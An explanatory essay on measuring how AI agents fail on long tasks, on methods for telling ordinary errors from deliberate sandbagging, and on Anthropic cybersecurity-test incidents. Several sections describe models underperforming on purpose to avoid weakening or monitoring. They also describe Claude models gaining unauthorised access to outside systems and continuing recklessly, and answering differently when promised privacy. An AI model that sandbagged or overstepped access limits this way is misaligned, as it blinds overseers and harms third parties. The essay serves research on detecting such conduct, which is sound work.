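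Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the one calculated directly from the company's data, because he allows for two kinds of failure that may not be the agent's fault: those caused by ambiguous or impossible requests, and those caused by broken tools. Such failures can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of four hours, so its 80% horizon is 77 minutes. If 15% of all requests, whatever their length, also fail for unrelated reasons, the 50% horizon drops to just over three hours. The 80% horizon drops to 21 minutes, because the unrelated failures account for 15 of the 20 percentage points of failure that the threshold allows.

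One reply to Naam is that the two datasets measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while the estimates for OpenAI's tasks may reflect how quickly its own researchers would do them. Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's participants. A tenfold difference would turn OpenAI's 16 minutes into 160 minutes of a newcomer's time and cut the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would cut the gap to between about sevenfold and twofold.

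Expert speed could therefore explain most of the difference if OpenAI's estimates are for people who know the work. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time a human would take. If its classifier estimated the time for an average programmer, the correction should be smaller.

Another reply is that an agent can fail a task it could have done with a fuller brief. METR gives people and agents the same self-contained instructions, but a researcher's request may depend on last week's meeting or on habits that nobody in the team has written down. These failures matter as much as any others to a company deciding whether to delegate a job, but they are weaker evidence that errors accumulate, because a misunderstood request can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a ten-hour one.

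Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. Expert speed cannot easily explain this, because a fixed ratio between the speeds of experts and newcomers would not change the growth rate. A shift towards messier tasks could explain it, and four months is a short period for judging a trend. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data cannot be used to measure growth.

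The gap's effect on forecasts depends on that growth rate. If horizons in real work doubled every 131 days, as METR's have since 2023, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 22 months. If they grow more slowly than METR's, the delay will keep getting longer.

Anthropic's internal figures measure how much of its work Claude does, not how often Claude fails. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people, according to Infobae.

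### Professional work outside AI companies

AI researchers are unusual users because they know the tools well and do most of their work on computers. Evidence from other professions is more limited, but it also suggests that missing context and questions of judgement cause many failures.

In 2025, OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in a benchmark called GDPval. Professionals compared the models' work with people's work without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, came close to human performance overall. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* observes that models did best when the prompt contained the whole brief, the data and the formatting rules, and worse in occupations where people build relationships over time or have to work out what a client really wants. The test is more than a year old, and later models are far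 stronger, but its results fit what METR found about messy tasks.

The same contrast appears within single research software projects. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which scientists used agents to repair or rewrite their programs. In one, agents rebuilt a program of more than 20,000 lines that works out where fragments of genetic code belong in a genome. The team could check the new version against the old one by running both on the same 10,000 fragments, and the results matched more than 99.8% of the time.

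Even when a new program's output matches the old program's, both may be scientifically wrong. Across the eight projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the science was correct, and much of the scientists' effort moved from writing code to verifying it. Errors in scientific assumptions were the hardest for the agents to repair, because comparing outputs could not expose them.

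The Remote Labor Index avoids one weakness of OpenAI's data. Its tasks are freelance projects that clients originally paid people to do, so the clients had no reason to choose work that suited an agent. Yet in the 2026 update, agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer.

That result makes more sense if an agent often lacks one essential skill, such as transcribing music, because it will then fail any project that requires the skill, whether the rest of the work takes three hours or 30. The result is hard to explain if most failures come from small errors that add up over many hours.

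## Telling ordinary error from deliberate failure

An agent that fails important tasks more often than routine ones may be making more mistakes because the work is harder, or it may be failing on purpose when a lot depends on the result. Researchers call deliberate failure sandbagging when a model does it to hide its abilities from testers, and it can be hard to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which testers could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from harmless ones.

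Three explanations for a high failure rate make different predictions about what happens when someone runs a task again or changes it.

| Explanation | Same task, many runs | Same task, different stakes or incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated slips | Some runs succeed and others fail, with errors in different places | No change |
| A step beyond the agent's ability | Every run fails, usually at the same step | No change |
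| Deliberate underperformance | Any pattern | The failure rate changes |

Repeating a task helps to distinguish slips from missing skills, but it cannot rule out deliberate failure, because an agent that wanted to fail could do so every time or only occasionally. To detect intent, a tester has to change the agent's reasons for failing while keeping the task equally difficult.

### Repeated runs of the same task

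GPT-5 attempted each of METR's medium-length tasks six times. It succeeded all six times on about a third of them, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an even chance of success, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks. Slips that are equally likely on every task therefore cannot explain the results.

Accumulated slips would explain the mixed results, and a missing skill would explain the tasks that GPT-5 never completed. But six failures are weak evidence of a missing skill, because an agent with a 39% success rate would still fail six times in a row about 5% of the time. After 30 straight failures, the same reasoning would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 10%.

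Slips alone can make an agent fail almost every run of a long task, so even a much longer series of failures would not prove that the agent can't do a particular step. Where each run goes wrong is more informative. Slips should occur at different points in the task, whereas a missing skill should stop the agent at the same point each time, as happened to GPT-5.2 in the checkers puzzle. A broken grader would also fail every run, but the agent's work would be sound.

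None of this bears on deliberate failure, because METR did not vary the stakes between runs.

### Bias and variance in models' errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to study whether models fail consistently or erratically. They reasoned that a model competently pursuing the wrong goal would keep producing the same unwanted result, while a "hot mess" would produce a different one each time. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

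error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average response is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual responses scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

incoherence = total variance / total error

The measure runs from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when none are. The table shows a squared-error version of it for a four-option question whose correct answer is A.

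| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| All four equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

If the correct answer is A, a model that always answers B and one that switches between B, C and D are both wrong every time, but only the second is inconsistent. For its main results on multiple-choice questions, the paper uses a measure based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities. The other versions of the measure gave similar results.

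Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tests included science questions, 5,700 general knowledge questions, the bug reports in SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 responses to each question. They asked each science and general knowledge question three times with each of 10 different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

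They then sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, or by the number of actions for SWE-bench. Incoherence rose with length for all the models and tests. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest but rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same incoherence at a given length of reasoning, even though the larger ones made fewer errors.

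Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as incoherent or slightly more so, though that trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduced incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. Agents often cannot use this remedy, because they cannot take an irreversible action repeatedly and average the results.

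Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They still worry about badly chosen training goals, which would produce consistent errors.

### Objections to the incoherence measure

Critics objected that "incoherence" here means something much narrower than in ordinary speech. On a task with a single pass-or-fail check and a success rate of p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the squared-error version of incoherence is p. By this measure, an agent that passes 999 runs out of 1,000 is 99.9% incoherent, and one that fails every time is perfectly coherent. In response, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to use the term "error incoherence" and to explain that the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

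Consistent errors are also poor evidence of a wrong goal, because a missing skill produces them too. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the METR tasks where its results were mixed. Its incoherence across all tasks of that length would be only about 17%, because most of its error came from tasks it never completed. The other 83% of its error would count as bias, although nothing suggests that GPT-5 meant to fail.

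Inconsistent errors do not rule out intent either. A model failing deliberately might fail at random, because a regular pattern would be easier to notice, and the measure would then count its deliberate failures as inconsistency.

Another objection, which Hägele and colleagues partly accept, is that longer reasoning may only mark harder questions. They therefore also compared responses to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer responses were considerably more incoherent. Similar results on SWE-bench, where they divided runs by the number of actions, suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

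That comparison still does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Critics pointed out that if a question has one tempting answer reached by a short argument and several others reached by long ones, long responses will vary more no matter who is answering. A response may also run long because the model is already confused. When the researchers increased reasoning through the models' settings, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They did not investigate the mechanism, but they describe the link between length and incoherence as their most robust finding.

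The study supports the claim that long tasks produce many inconsistent failures. It provides less evidence about deliberate failure, because it didn't test whether the models' scores dropped when they had a reason to do badly.

### Matching tasks by difficulty and length

Because important tasks tend to be longer, and possibly harder, a fair comparison has to match high-stakes tasks with low-stakes tasks of the same length and difficulty. Suppose an agent makes errors on 0.5% of easy steps and 2% of hard steps, regardless of the stakes, and never repairs an error. A company gives it 1,000 low-stakes tasks and 1,000 high-stakes tasks.

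| Kind of task | Failure rate | Low-stakes tasks | Low-stakes failures | High-stakes tasks | High-stakes failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy steps | 5% | 600 | 30 | 100 | 5 |
| 10 hard steps | 18% | 200 | 36 | 200 | 36 |
| 50 easy steps | 22% | 150 | 33 | 200 | 44 |
| 50 hard steps | 64% | 50 | 32 | 500 | 320 |
| All tasks | | 1,000 | 131 | 1,000 | 405 |

The agent fails 40.5% of the high-stakes tasks and 13.1% of the low-stakes ones. The whole gap comes from the mix of tasks, even though it looks suspicious. Within each row, high-stakes and low-stakes tasks have the same failure rate.

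Matching can also reveal a gap that is not visible in the raw figures. Suppose a cautious company gives the agent only short high-stakes tasks, 900 with easy steps and 100 with hard ones. The agent deliberately fails some of them, which raises its failure rate by 7 percentage points on each kind, to 12% on tasks with easy steps and 25% on tasks with hard ones. It then fails 13.3% of its high-stakes tasks overall, almost the same as the 13.1% for low-stakes tasks.

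The difficulty ratings must not come from the failures under investigation. If analysts rate a high-stakes task as hard because the agent failed it, they will mistake deliberate failures for errors caused by difficulty. They could use another agent's results instead, but different agents find different tasks hard. Tasks within groups as broad as those in the table may also differ in difficulty, so a gap that remains after matching is a reason to investigate rather than proof of intent.

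### Changing the stakes of an identical task

An experiment avoids most of these problems by using the same tasks throughout. A tester writes two versions of each task that differ only in the stated consequences, runs both many times in fresh contexts, and has graders score the results without knowing which version produced them. Slips and missing skills should then affect the scores for both versions equally.

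Stating that an error would have very serious consequences may not be enough, because it gives most agents a reason to take more care, not to fail. The experiment therefore also needs a version in which the agent benefits from doing badly. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model ordinary data-analysis questions but presents them as a test of whether it could falsify research results. It tells the model that it has already answered 10 questions correctly, that one more correct answer will lead to a procedure that removes its capacity for sabotage and considerably weakens it, and that a low score will keep it in use. If the model does worse than on the same questions without this story, it has a tendency to sandbag, even if it has never done so in a real test of dangerous abilities.

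Extra text can also change a model's performance even when the model isn't failing on purpose. A warning about deaths might distract it, or make it stop and ask for approval when the grader expects a finished answer. The tester can check for distraction by adding a passage of the same length unrelated to the agent's interests.

Small effects take many runs to detect. A tester needs about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 20% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes only about 80 runs of each.

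On multiple-choice tests, a very low score can by itself be evidence of deliberate failure. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from tests psychologists use to detect people who fake memory problems. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. The odds of getting 10 or fewer right are below 1 in 1,000, so a person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

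But a model can fail deliberately without scoring below chance. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), researchers told small models to underperform, and none scored significantly below chance in any of 12 cases. Llama-3-8B, for example, complied by favouring certain positions in the list of options, choosing E or F 58% of the time. Most agent tasks also have no chance level to compare against, because tasks such as writing a working program can't be done by guessing.

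*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses an agent's sequence of scores to tell deliberate failure from ordinary error. The test needs no access to the agent's inner workings, but it was proposed for a theoretical setting where testing ends once the agent seems too dangerous, and real evaluations are rarely that simple.

### When a model suspects a test

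The experiment works only if the model believes what the prompt says about the stakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to the company, a model that recognises a test might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it wants to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A model may therefore underperform deliberately without having a harmful goal.

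A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. If the model thinks both versions are tests, it may ignore the stated stakes and perform equally well on both, even though it would fail on purpose in real work. If only the more dramatic version seems artificial, the model may behave differently on that version because it suspects a test, not because of the stakes.

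Measuring errors in real work partly avoids this problem. A company that rehearses database changes on a copy of its records could compare how often an agent makes errors on the copy and on the live system, where the stakes are real. It would use different but equally difficult changes on each, so that the agent cannot benefit from practice. But the company would need many changes to detect a small difference, and someone should still check the live ones before they take effect.

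### Anthropic's security test incidents

Real incidents do not always fit one of the three explanations. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

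In July, Anthropic explained three of the incidents as operational failures in which the models seemed to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation, which relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on with the task.

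The misjudgements favoured continuing, so random slips do not explain them well. A lack of ability does not explain them well either. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 identified a result as coming from a real system in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be real.

Deliberate underperformance does not explain the behavior either, since the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to hide evidence of what the models had done. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. In follow-up questioning, it acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, but 27% when it was promised that its answer would stay private.

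Anthropic also edited the record of the incidents and reran parts of them, in a test similar to the experiment with matched tasks. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that they might be, but had little effect on its actions. It abandoned its original plan only when the record stated outright that the system was on the public internet. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the context, but in only 40% when three more turns followed. Its own recent actions apparently made it more likely to continue, much as a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely in self-conditioning.

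The outcomes also varied between runs. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who ran the evaluation six times would have about a 24% chance of seeing no such actions. A systematic tendency to misbehave can therefore appear in only some of a model's runs.

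Anthropic later tested newer models in simulated versions of the security tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the lower rates would apply to real systems.
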